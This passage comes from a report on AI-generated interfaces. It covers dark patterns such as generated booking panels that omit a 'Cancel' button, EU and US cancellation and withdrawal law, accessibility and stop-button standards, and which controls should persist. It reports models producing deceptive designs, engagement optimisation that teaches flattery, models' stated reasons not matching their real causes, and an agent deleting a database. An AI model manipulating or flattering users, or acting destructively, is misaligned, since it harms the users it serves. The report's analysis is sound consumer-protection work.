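The cause may be training data that contains many pages inviting people to join and few that let them leave. Chen, Shen and colleagues suggest that their models favoured eye-catching elements because these are common in training data or easy to code, but they did not test either explanation.

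An instruction from the operator, the company that deploys the model, may have led to the omission. In the audit, ordinary business goals raised the share of components with deceptive designs by about 16 percentage points.

Finally, the company may have optimised the system for engagement or sales. If it tests thousands of panels and keeps those that lead to the most completed bookings, it could end up keeping one without "Cancel" because fewer people back out. This could happen without anyone writing an instruction to remove the button or even looking at the panel. Shi and colleagues describe a similar process in text, where rewarding a model for answers people rate as helpful can also teach it to flatter them.

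A company could tell these causes apart by saving each panel with the instructions and model version that produced it, and by checking how the company chose among designs. Users can't make these checks because they have only the panel and perhaps a screenshot.

### Can a design be a dark pattern if nobody intended it?

Some definitions of dark patterns require intent. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect web-browsing AI agents, calls the intent to deceive or manipulate users "central" to the definition. Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate people. On this view, a cancel button lost by chance is an anti-pattern rather than a dark pattern. The programmer Andrew Koenig coined the term "anti-pattern" in 1995 for a common but poor solution to a problem. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*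 (2026) likewise distinguishes deceptive patterns from anti-patterns, which it describes as poor design decisions.

It is important to distinguish design mistakes from deliberate traps because "dark pattern" is an accusation, and it would be a much weaker one if it covered every badly placed button. The appropriate response also depends on intent, since a bug report can address a mistake but a regulator may need to step in when a team set out to trap customers.

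Gray and colleagues disagree, and apply the term to designs that impair a user's ability to make free and informed choices "regardless of the designer's intent". When they showed draft definitions to a network of researchers, lawyers and regulators, those who responded supported focusing on how the designs work rather than on intent. Shi and colleagues also include "emergent" manipulation, which arises from a model's training without anyone planning it.

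The argument for leaving intent out of the definition is stronger for generated interfaces than for ordinary ones. A user who can't end a trial pays the same fee whether or not anyone intended the obstacle. Intent is hard to prove even when a human team has left emails and design drafts, and a generated panel may have no designer whose intentions anyone could examine. If the definition required intent, a company could escape the label by letting a model design the interface.

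The explanations that models gave in the audit do not fill this gap. The models produced them because the researchers asked for reasons, and a model's statement that it chose red to "create urgency" may not describe what actually produced the colour.

Judging a single panel by its effect is difficult because a faulty panel can look exactly like a manipulative one. The difference is easier to tell from the direction of the errors across many panels. A model that omits "Confirm" as often as "Cancel" is unreliable but doesn't push users either way. If it almost always includes "Confirm" but often omits "Cancel", its panels steer users towards buying, and it is fair to call that a "dark pattern" whatever the cause.

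Intent still matters for blame. A company may not know at first that its panels tend to omit the cancel button. But once it has seen the complaints or its own figures and leaves the system unchanged, it too is acting "knowingly".

### Redrawing a hostile page for the user

AI-generated interfaces can also work in the user's favour. For example, an assistant could read a travel club's account page that has a faint cancellation link and three appeals to stay, then generate a panel with one clear "End trial" button.

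There is little evidence that models are good at making interfaces less manipulative. Chen, Shen and colleagues report a 2025 experiment by Schäfer and colleagues, who told OpenAI's GPT-4o to make parts of websites less manipulative. It removed the code behind potential dark patterns in 45 per cent of cases, but it sometimes added new ones. Newer models may well do better, but a tool that sometimes adds manipulative features would need checking even if it performed well on average.

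According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a tool called Dark Pita tells users when a page contains a dark pattern (a manipulative design), explains the pattern's purpose and lets them modify the page. Fifteen people used it for two weeks, but its developers did not test whether it changed users' decisions. It was built for fixed interfaces, so it might not work on a panel that changes after every message.

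Redrawing works best against interface interference, where the fair option exists but is hard to see. Enlarging the faint link solves the problem. But if the club accepts cancellations only by phone, a new cancel button would mislead the user unless the assistant could make the call.

Sneaking is harder to fix because the assistant has to notice the trick before removing it. *DECEPTICON* notes that covertly added costs succeed against an AI agent when it overlooks them or fails to take the extra step needed to avoid them. If the assistant misses a renewal fee in the small print, the panel it generates will omit the fee. A user might have found the fee on the original page, so the assistant should keep that page easy to open.

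The user also has to trust whoever runs the assistant. A company with no stake in the travel club has little reason to hide the option to leave, but one that earns a commission on each membership has the same incentive as the club to hide it.

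## Which controls do laws and standards already require to stay in place?

Some companies that hide the option to end a contract are already breaking the law. Since June 2026, EU rules have required many online sellers to keep a withdrawal button with a prescribed label available for a set period, which is close to requiring a persistent control. But lawmakers did not write these rules with generative interfaces in mind. Most of the duties fall on sellers and concern contracts, so applying them to a panel that lasts for one message often requires interpretation.

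### The EU withdrawal function

People who buy something online in the EU usually have 14 days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) has required sellers to provide a control for withdrawing in the interface. The directive is mainly about financial services, but Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* explains that this requirement applies in other sectors too.

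Better Regulation's *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023) reproduces the legal wording, which requires a withdrawal function labelled "withdraw from contract here" or an equally clear alternative. The function must be prominent, easy to reach and "continuously available throughout the withdrawal period". The consumer gives or confirms their name, the contract and where to send the confirmation, then presses a second button labelled "confirm withdrawal". The seller must acknowledge the withdrawal in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email.

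According to the directive's recitals, which explain the law but create no duties of their own, a consumer who has logged in should not have to identify themselves again, and nobody should have to download an app to leave a contract they didn't make through it. The recitals also state that sellers can link to the withdrawal function and let people withdraw from only part of an order.

The law fixes the button's meaning and effect but not its position. A panel that disappears after one message cannot meet a 14-day requirement by itself, so the function must also exist somewhere more durable, such as an orders page in the host frame or the seller's own website. It is less clear whether every later panel must show the function, because the law requires it to be prominent "on the online interface", which could mean the whole application or the current screen. A permanent link in the host frame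 would probably satisfy both readings.

Because the rule is in a directive, it applies to sellers through national laws. Countries had until 19 December 2025 to pass them, according to Mondaq. Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported before the June start date that Belgium had not yet passed its law. If a country is late, consumers generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

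The function is mandatory only for contracts that carry a right of withdrawal, which excludes much of the weekend trip. The European Parliament and Council's Consumer Rights Directive, *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), exempts hotel rooms booked for particular dates from that right and excludes passenger transport from most of its rules. Membership of a club that gives travel discounts does seem to carry the right, because it resembles the BahnCard 25, a German card that gives a discount on train fares. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that buying the card is not a contract for passenger transport, so the buyer has a right to withdraw.

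A consumer who takes the club's free trial may even get that right twice. In a 2023 case about the learning platform Sofatutor, the court held that a trial that renews for a fee normally comes with one withdrawal period, which starts when the consumer signs up. If the seller did not clearly explain the later fee, the consumer gets another period when the paid term begins. If the generated sign-up panel left out the fee, the club might therefore have to offer the withdrawal function again.

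### Buttons for paying and for leaving later

The Consumer Rights Directive also regulates the button that commits a consumer to pay. The button must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. If the label is vaguer, a consumer who pressed the button is not bound by the contract. This rule covers train tickets as well as hotel bookings.

The court applied this rule to a hotel booking in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022). A customer reserved rooms through Booking.com by pressing a button whose German label meant "complete booking", but didn't turn up, and the hotel demanded a cancellation fee. The court held that only the words on the button, not the surrounding page, count in deciding whether the duty to pay is clear. It left the German court to decide whether "booking" was clear enough. In the weekend trip example, the button reads "Confirm". That label is risky for the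 seller, because showing a price beside it would not help. A model that rewrites labels could also make a valid button invalid from one panel to the next.

EU law does not generally require a button for ending a contract after the withdrawal period, but some countries do. Since July 2022, German law has required companies that sell subscriptions through a website to provide a cancellation button. It must be easy to reach and permanently available, whereas the withdrawal function is required only during the withdrawal period. The cancellation button's label must say "cancel contracts here" (in German) or something equally clear, and a second button confirms the cancellation.

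Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If someone can let a club use their location with one tap in a generated panel, making them go through four settings pages to withdraw that consent is hard to defend.

### Rules on manipulative design

The EU's best-known rule on dark patterns is Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. The article forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed choices. It does not require any particular button, but the European Commission may issue guidance on specific practices, including making a service harder to leave than to join.

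Article 25 has two large gaps. According to DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026), it binds only providers of online platforms, which the act defines as services that store information for users and spread it to the public. That includes a marketplace with public listings and possibly an assistant with a public gallery of shared chats, but probably not a private conversation with an assistant. The article's second paragraph, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also excludes practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. Since the directive covers most dealings between companies and consumers, Article 25 probably adds little to the trip example.

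The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading consumers, and it counts onerous or disproportionate barriers to ending a contract as one sign of an aggressive practice. A "Cancel" button that only closes the panel could well be misleading if the user believes they have cancelled a booking.

The company could not defend itself by showing that it meant no harm or that only one person saw the panel. In 2015, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the Hungarian cable company UPC had given a departing subscriber the wrong end date for his billing period. The court held that this was a misleading practice even though it affected only one consumer, and that the lack of intent was irrelevant. For financial services, the recitals of the 2023 directive similarly describe dark patterns as distorting choices "either on purpose or in effect". So EU law largely settles, for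 its own purposes, the dispute about whether a design can be manipulative if its designer didn't intend it to be.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the national governments have yet to take positions, and the text can still change.

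Article 10 would extend the general ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). That would remove the doubt about whether an assistant counts as a platform. A blacklist would name designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it without new legislation. Fines could reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

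The proposal would also require a termination button for every online subscription and let people keep the right to reach a human, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*. Before a free trial could become a paid subscription, the business would have to remind the consumer and get their active acceptance, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial*. This would protect the travel club's customers better than a well-placed button, because someone who forgot about the trial would pay nothing.

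Users could also switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling. Digital commissioner Henna Virkkunen said this option must be "very visible" (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens in Parliament, fears it will become another cookie banner. A generative interface might make the problem worse if it asked users for the same choice on each new screen.

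The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, which the blog describes as short for a redesign on this scale. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the proposal would protect people who deal with AI agents.

### A stop button for high-risk AI

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is one of the few legal provisions that mention a stop button for an AI system. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output and to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

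This provision does not yet apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as toys and medical devices.

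Annex III covers areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. Travel booking isn't among them, so a travel assistant would normally fall outside Article 14 even after 2027. The stop button is also for whoever the deploying organisation puts in charge of oversight, so a bank could meet the requirement with a control on an employee's screen that its customers never see.

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation already applies and is not limited to high-risk systems. But it covers only manipulation that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and a lost refund on a train ticket would probably not be enough.

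### The United States after click-to-cancel

In October 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, adopted a rule that would have required companies to make a subscription as easy to cancel as to start (Techdirt, *New FTC Rules Make It Easier To Cancel Services*, 2024). A federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, struck it down on 8 July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to apply.

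The court objected to the FTC's procedure and did not decide whether the rule was a good one. The FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of a rule's costs, benefits and alternatives for public comment if the rule will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC first estimated a smaller effect and skipped this step. It still did not publish the analysis after one of its hearing officers found that the cost would exceed the threshold. The FTC can therefore try again, and in December 2025 it invited comments on a petition for a new rule.

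The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 still requires companies that charge people until they cancel to disclose the terms, obtain informed consent and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. The act does not define "simple". A cancel button that appears in only some generated panels is arguably not a simple mechanism, but that interpretation is not settled.

The FTC relied on this act in its case against Amazon, alleging that people who tried to leave Prime, Amazon's paid membership, faced four pages, six clicks and 15 options. Amazon employees called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. In September 2025, a judge found that Amazon had broken the act by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. Days later, as the trial was starting, the company settled for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting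 wrongdoing.

Amazon's Prime settlement requires the company to show a clear button for declining Prime and to let people cancel by the same method they used to join. If other companies were held to the same terms, someone who joined a travel club through an assistant could insist on canceling through the assistant. But a settlement binds only the parties, and future cases will have to settle what counts as a "simple" way to cancel.

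*Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US* (Williams, 2026) surveys the rules that states and cities have passed on their own. New York City has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start since 1 October 2026, according to *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026). California lets a company make a last offer to an online customer who is cancelling, but only if a button marked "click to cancel", or similar words, stays on display next to the offer. This requirement is unusually specific for a law, and a tester could check whether a generated screen meets it.

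### Accessibility standards and screens that exist once

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), are technical standards that become binding when a law or contract adopts them. Version 2.2, from 2023, has three criteria on consistency and one on preventing serious mistakes.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
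| Consistent navigation | Navigation that recurs across pages keeps the same relative order | A page may omit it |
| Consistent identification | Components with the same function have consistent names and icons | One name may cover two different functions |
| Consistent help | Help options that recur, such as a phone number or chat, keep the same place in the order of the page | A site need not offer help |
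| Error prevention (legal, financial, data) | The user can reverse a submission, or the page checks it for errors, or the user can review and correct it first | Any one of these is enough, so undo is optional |

A button renamed from "Cancel" to "Change plans" fails consistent identification if it still does the same thing. It passes if it keeps the name "Cancel" but starts closing the panel instead of cancelling the booking, although this change is more dangerous. To fail that change, a tester would have to use another criterion, which requires labels to describe their purpose.

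WCAG's consistency criteria apply only to items repeated on several pages within "a set of web pages", defined as pages that share a common purpose and come from the same author, group or organisation. The definition doesn't require the pages to last or to exist at the same time. If an assistant gave each booking panel its own web address, the panels could form a set even if nobody saw any of them twice.

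WCAG's consistency criteria compare controls across a set of web pages, and a web page is whatever loads from a single address. In one of the W3C's own examples, an email program whose inbox, contacts and calendar all appear at one address counts as one page. By the same reasoning, a chat that redraws its panel 20 times at one address is still one page, so the criteria don't require its controls to stay consistent between redraws. The criteria apply even less often to apps outside the browser. For these, the W3C replaces "set of web pages" with "set of software programs" and notes that such sets are extremely rare.

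An auditor could sensibly treat each panel as a page, although this goes beyond the text of the criteria. Each panel does the job of a page, and the purpose of the criteria, which is to let people with disabilities predict where things are, applies fully. The criteria on navigation and help also make an exception for changes that the user initiates. This exception should not cover buttons that move when a user asks for a later train, because the user did not ask to rearrange them, though a company might argue that the request initiated the change.

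The error prevention requirement avoids this problem because it applies to a single page. A panel that takes payment has to meet the requirement, however briefly the panel exists. For the non-refundable hotel, that means checking for errors or letting the user review the booking before paying.

The European Accessibility Act has required online shops and many other consumer services in the EU to be accessible since June 2025. Companies usually show that they comply by following a European technical standard based on WCAG. That standard long used WCAG 2.1, which has no consistent help criterion, so a company's exact duty depends on which edition of the standard applies.

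### The emergency stop on machines

The emergency stop on factory machines is a precedent for protecting a control. The international standard for it, ISO 13850, requires the function to be available and operational at all times. A single human action must be enough to trigger it, and it must override all other functions in every operating mode. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets the device, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The button is red, and any background behind it is yellow.

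The standard also covers a problem much like a "Cancel" button that no longer cancels. Some machines have portable control panels that workers can unplug, and in an emergency someone could hit the red button on a disconnected panel with no effect. Manufacturers therefore have to prevent confusion between active and inactive buttons, for example with a light that is on only while the button works or a cover that hides the button when it doesn't. They also have to provide at least one fixed emergency stop on the machine.

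ISO 13850 does not apply to a booking assistant, and the comparison between machines and software has limits. Stopping a machine usually makes it safer, but stopping an assistant halfway through a payment may leave the user with a train ticket and no hotel booking. Under the standard, an emergency stop may also only supplement guards and other protection.

### What the trip panel must show

The table applies current EU law to the weekend trip, assuming that the user buys three separate contracts as a consumer.

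| Control or information | Train tickets | Hotel room | Travel club trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order button that makes the duty to pay clear | Required | Required | Probably required, although payment comes later |
| Notice before paying that there is no right to withdraw | Not required | Required | Does not apply |
| Withdrawal function | Not required | Not required | Very probably required, for 14 days |
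| Button for ending the contract after that | Not required | Not required | Required in Germany; EU-wide only if the new act passes |
| Stop or undo button for the assistant | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The train company has promised to refund the tickets and must not obstruct anyone who asks for a refund, but these obligations do not require it to put a refund button in the assistant's panel.

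The first two columns could change if the purchases are not separate. Under EU package travel rules from 2015, transport and a hotel for the same trip can form a package when a trader offers them at a total price, and the panel shows a total price. The traveller could then cancel both before departure for a reasonable fee, whatever the hotel's own terms, and the organiser would be responsible for the whole trip. A model that adds up two prices and puts one "Confirm" button underneath may therefore change the user's rights, depending on how the companies sell and charge for the trip.

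### Who is responsible for a generated screen?

Nobody can sue or fine the model itself, because it has no legal personality. In 2024, after a chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The decision came from a small-claims body and binds no other court, but most judges would probably agree with it.

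EU law makes the trader who enters into the contract responsible for the withdrawal function and the order button, even if the trader acts through somebody else. In *Fuhrmann-2*, the hotel stood to lose its fee because of a label on Booking.com. By analogy, the travel club would be responsible for a missing withdrawal function even if the assistant's model had left it out. The club may have no control over what the model draws, so it would need a contract with the assistant's maker that guarantees the function. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, brands would similarly have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers they pay follow the rules.

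The maker of the assistant has duties too. If it sells the trip in its own name, it is the trader. If it lets users make contracts with other companies, it probably runs an online marketplace, and it must then tell users whether each seller is a business and, where relevant, how the parties share their obligations. The ban on misleading practices also covers anyone acting on a trader's behalf, which might include an assistant that earns a commission from the club. An assistant that works only for its user is less likely to be covered, and no clear rule applies to a maker that takes no money from the seller and whose assistant generates a misleading panel by mistake.

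New EU product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a user who lost only a refund because of the faulty panel would have to claim under contract or consumer law instead.

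## Which controls should persist whatever the model draws?

A control should persist if losing it could do serious harm and the user could not easily get it back by asking. Most of what a model draws can safely disappear. If a map vanishes after a redraw, for example, the user can ask for it again. A button that stops the assistant needs more protection, as does the option to cancel a trial that the user has forgotten. The law specifies which controls must persist for a few kinds of contract, but leaves most of these choices to designers.

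Controls protect user agency, which is a person's ability to form their own aims, act on them through a system and recognise the results as their own doing. Designers need to understand this purpose to choose well which controls should persist. Most research covers only part of user agency.

### What researchers mean by agency

*How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction (HCI) and found that only 58 explicitly defined the terms. The papers used them in several senses, often more than one at a time. In 122 papers, agency involved execution, or taking a direct part in carrying out a task. In 99, it involved decision, or making the choices. Forty-one papers examined whether the outcome matched the user's own values and goals, whoever brought it about, and 24 examined how technology shapes those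 goals.

Making a decision, carrying it out and getting a result that suits you don't always go together. Someone who picks a train and leaves the booking to an assistant keeps the decision but gives up execution. If they let the assistant pick the train, they may still get a trip that suits them perfectly. Similarly, on a small scale, the Maru study found that its screens fitted people's preferences better without making them feel much more in control.

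That feeling is called the sense of agency, which *The experience of agency in HCI* (Limerick, 2014) defines as the experience of controlling both one's body and the external environment. Psychologists often measure it indirectly, through an effect called intentional binding. When people deliberately cause something, they tend to perceive the time between their action and its result as shorter than it was.

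Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used this effect to study what happens when a computer carries out a person's instruction. In their second experiment, 50 people played an online game in which a ghost-like character won or lost points. They pressed the left or right arrow key in some rounds, and in others pressed the space bar to have the computer pick a direction at random. Either way, the computer announced the direction aloud and then moved the character.

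People perceived the gap between their key press and the announcement as shorter than it was, which suggests that they felt they had caused the announcement. The researchers found no such effect for the movement that followed, even when people had chosen its direction. But when asked directly, people mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction, and mostly said they had not if they had pressed the space bar.

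Playing a game about a ghost is very different from booking a hotel, and Bennett and colleagues note that it is unclear how the timing effect relates to conscious experience. If the result does apply to bookings, a user who presses "Cancel train and request full refund" will more readily see the refund as their own doing than one who types "sort this out". Didion and colleagues suggest adding friction, such as an extra step before an action, when people ought to think about their responsibility for it.

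People also tend to feel less agency as a machine does more of the work. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), users rated their sense of agency lower as the robot became more autonomous. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, found a weaker sense of agency with more automation, but a stronger one when the automation was more reliable. The loss may be worth accepting. Someone who can't lift a cup may gladly give up some feeling of control to have a robot lift it.

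The feeling of control can also be false. Bennett and colleagues review experiments in which electrical stimulation moved people's muscles before they could react. When the researchers delayed the stimulation slightly, people felt more strongly that they had acted, although the machine still moved first. Bennett and colleagues warn that a feeling of control can hide the removal of real control. The "Cancel" button that only closes the panel similarly leaves the user feeling in charge of a booking that still stands. So when designers decide which controls to keep, what users can actually change is a better guide than whether they feel in control.

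### The 1997 debate over software agents

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) is a debate over how much people should hand over to software. Ben Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at the things they are working on and change them in quick, reversible steps, with immediate results. His FilmFinder, for example, showed 1,500 films as coloured dots that people could filter with sliders. He argued that people will take responsibility for what they do with a system if they can understand it and predict its behaviour.

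Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory built software agents, programs that learn a person's preferences and act for them while they do something else. One could sell a second-hand CD, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9. Maes argued that computers were becoming more complex while their users had less training, so people would have to delegate. She said she wouldn't want to repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it.

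Maes and Shneiderman ended up closer in their views than they began. Maes said that agents complement a good interface, and that users must be able to bypass them and "never feel out of control". Shneiderman accepted software that adapts "below the table", as long as the part people use stays predictable. For example, a driver turns the key and presses the accelerator, and the engine makes its own adjustments out of sight.

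Generative interfaces upset this compromise because the model now adapts the part above the table. It is as if a car moved its brake pedal to suit each journey. Maes's case for delegation still holds, and a host planning a dinner party has good reason not to want a screen full of sliders. But she focused on tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm. A mistake in the weekend trip could cost the user the price of a hotel room. Her condition that users can bypass the agent matters much more there, and they can rely on a bypass only if the agent doesn't redraw it.

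### Five criteria

The most obvious criterion is how much a missing control would harm the user. Someone with no way to cancel a membership could be charged a fee every month, while losing a photo gallery would do them little harm.

An urgent control needs a fixed place because people have no time to search for it in an emergency. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman replied that people in emergencies "can only do what's rehearsed and predictable". People can't rehearse reaching for a button if it is somewhere else each time.

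A control must be available before an action starts if nobody can undo the action or if the damage takes only seconds, as in the database deletion that Mallett described in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). Otherwise, losing the control for a while is only a nuisance, provided the user can restore the earlier state afterwards.

Another reason to make a control persist is that it works against the operator's interests. If a company loses money each time someone presses a button, it has little reason to notice that its model has stopped drawing that button.

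Finally, would the user know to ask for the control? Most people know that an assistant can stop, but many may not know that it keeps notes about them from earlier chats, and those who don't know won't ask to see them.

Harm, urgency and irreversibility determine how bad it would be to lose a control, while the operator's interests and the user's knowledge determine whether anyone is likely to fix the problem. Frequency of use is not a criterion, because people may need some of the most important controls only once. These criteria rest more on argument than on experiments with generated screens, and they don't produce a score. A designer who cares more about privacy than money could reasonably weigh them differently.

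A control can also persist to different degrees. If it has a fixed place, it always appears in the same spot in the host frame. If it has only a fixed meaning, it can move, but it keeps the same label and effect and appears whenever the user needs it. If it is available on request, the model draws it when the user asks.

### Eight controls, one by one

The **stop** control needs a fixed place, perhaps beside the message box, because an assistant that is spending money or deleting files can do serious and lasting harm within seconds. It should appear on every device from which the user can start or follow the work. Its label also needs one meaning. "Cancel" is too ambiguous, but "Stop" could always mean that the assistant will start nothing new.

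**Undo and history.** Users can't ask to reverse a mistake they haven't noticed, so the history of what the assistant has done needs a fixed place even more than the undo button does. Each entry can have its own undo control. "Undo" must not sometimes reverse a purchase and other times restore yesterday's layout.

**Confirmation of costly acts.** Few people think to ask an assistant to check with them before it buys something, and the operator may sell more if the assistant doesn't check. The interface must therefore ask for confirmation by default and show the price and terms. The "Confirm" button doesn't need a fixed place, and users may press it without reading if it is always under their thumb. Having to confirm takes away a little freedom in the short term, but people often accept that to have more freedom later. Bennett and colleagues mention people with mild cognitive impairment who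 accepted blocks on risky websites so that they could keep browsing independently.

The safest way to let users leave a service is a permanent list of everything that renews, with a date, a price and a way to cancel each item. Cancelling is rarely urgent until the day before a renewal, but the operator's interests are more directly opposed to the user's here than for any other control. A user who has forgotten a travel club membership also won't ask how to cancel it.

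Privacy and memory settings need a fixed place even if hardly anyone opens them, as with the rules panel in the Maru study. Nobody can take back information once it has reached another company, and the operator may profit from having it. The labels also need a fixed meaning, so "Delete" should erase a memory, not just hide it.

A link to human help should persist, and the assistant should not decide whether to show it, because people look for human help when the assistant has failed them. Human support is expensive, which gives the operator a reason to hide the link. Some companies, especially those with free products, may have no support staff, but they could at least link to the seller's contact details. Accounts of agency that stress independence leave out this control, but 54 of the papers in Bennett and colleagues' review stressed how people depend on one another.

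**Return to an earlier screen.** This control meets none of the criteria strongly, so it only needs to be available on request. The user remembers the screen and can ask for it, the operator loses nothing by showing it, and a short delay does no harm if the application has saved what the user typed. The control still needs a fixed meaning, because returning to a screen from before a payment must not suggest that the payment never happened.

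Users should always have a switch that turns interface generation off completely, which ChatGPT's "Layout and visuals" setting may not do. For most people the choice is a matter of taste, but someone whose screen reader can't interpret the generated panels may be unable to use the product without the switch. That person may also be unable to operate a switch inside the generated region, so it belongs in the host frame.

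| Control | Fixed place? | Fixed meaning | What can wait for a request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Yes, while the assistant is working | The assistant starts nothing new | A list of what had already gone through |
| Undo and history | Yes, for the history | "Undo" reverses an action, never just a redraw | Reversing several steps together |
| Confirmation of costly acts | No, but always before the act and beside the price | Nothing happens without it | Comparisons with other offers |
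| Leaving a service | Yes, in a list of everything that renews | The contract ends | A shortcut in the current panel |
| Privacy and memory settings | Yes | "Delete" erases the information | An explanation of each item |
| Help from a person | Yes | The user reaches a person or learns when one is available | A summary of the problem to pass on |
| Return to an earlier screen | No | The view changes, but no booking does | The control itself |
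| Switching generation off | Yes | Plain text in every chat until the user changes it back | Plain text for one answer |

### How much should stay fixed?

The controls in the table form a small fixed set, and the model decides everything else. The argument for this is that it protects people where mistakes do serious harm and keeps nearly all of what makes generated interfaces useful. People can also learn a few fixed locations, and help pages can describe them because they are the same for everyone. But a small set doesn't help people become skilled at their regular tasks. Someone who approves invoices every Friday would know where to find "Stop" but would still have to look for the invoices.

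That person might be better off with broad stability, in which the familiar interface stays as it is and the model adds material only at the edges. This fits Shneiderman's compromise and the experiments in which people liked extra copies of buttons as long as the originals stayed put. It lets practised users keep their speed and screen reader users keep the order they have learned. This is probably the best arrangement for software that people use every week, but it helps less when there is no familiar interface to preserve, as with a tool that a model builds for one dinner party.

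A more radical proposal is to fix no buttons and let people say what they want. "Undo" is the same word on every screen, and nobody has to look for it. People can also ask for things no designer provided for, such as "undo the hotel but keep the museum visit". A person who can't see the screen or use a mouse may find speaking far easier than looking for a button. The technology is improving too. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), users of this open-source agent can correct its work while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is still producing a response, on supported connections.

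Conklin, Capra and North (2026), in *Automating the Application of HCI Principles*, offer a related argument for letting the conversation determine which controls appear. In their design, a control appears only when the user first expresses a need for it, and it links back to the part of the conversation that produced it. Users would know what every button is for because they had asked for it, which would make the interface much easier to learn.

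Conklin and colleagues propose supplementing conversation with written instructions, called skills, which the model loads before it draws anything. One skill would require confirmation, a way to go back and a record for every action that affects the world. Their paper includes no user study, but it shows that even enthusiasts for on-demand interfaces can want some controls to appear without being requested.

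### Can "just say undo" replace the buttons?

Language works least well for controls that people don't know about, because an empty message box, unlike a labelled button, doesn't show what the user can do. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 users of conversational agents and described a gulf between what they expected and what they experienced. Today's assistants understand far more, but a user still has to think of the request. Someone joining a travel club, for example, is unlikely to ask how to leave it. If controls appeared only when the user expressed a need for them, the option to leave would appear only after the user had remembered the membership. They could ask "What can I do here?", but they would then depend on the model, and on the operator's instructions to it, for a complete answer.

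Telling the assistant "Make it next Tuesday" is often quicker than using a date picker, but a fixed button is usually faster for stopping or cancelling. In the booking-panel example, a practised user reached a control in 1.23 seconds. Typing "cancel the train and get my money back" could take ten seconds, and the model then has to process the request and may need the user to specify which train. Saying "stop" aloud is fast if the assistant is already listening.

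Speech input helps some people but excludes others, such as those who have a speech impairment, are sitting in a quiet train carriage or are using their third language. Maes said in 1997 that speech systems often failed to understand her accent. Recognition has improved greatly since then, but better recognition doesn't solve a problem Shneiderman raised. Speaking uses the same short-term memory that people need for solving problems, so giving a command aloud can interrupt their thinking more than pointing does.

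People may also feel less in control when they speak a command than when they press a key. In *Empirical Evidence for a Diminished Sense of Agency in Speech Interfaces*, Limerick, Moore and Coyle used intentional binding to compare saying "Go" with pressing a key, and concluded that voice commands weaken the sense of agency. The evidence is thin, with only 14 participants in each of the two experiments. In the first, the average effect was almost identical for keys and voice (about 46 milliseconds), although only the result for keys was statistically reliable. In the second, the averages were 94 milliseconds for keys and minus 10 for voice, but neither effect was statistically reliable.

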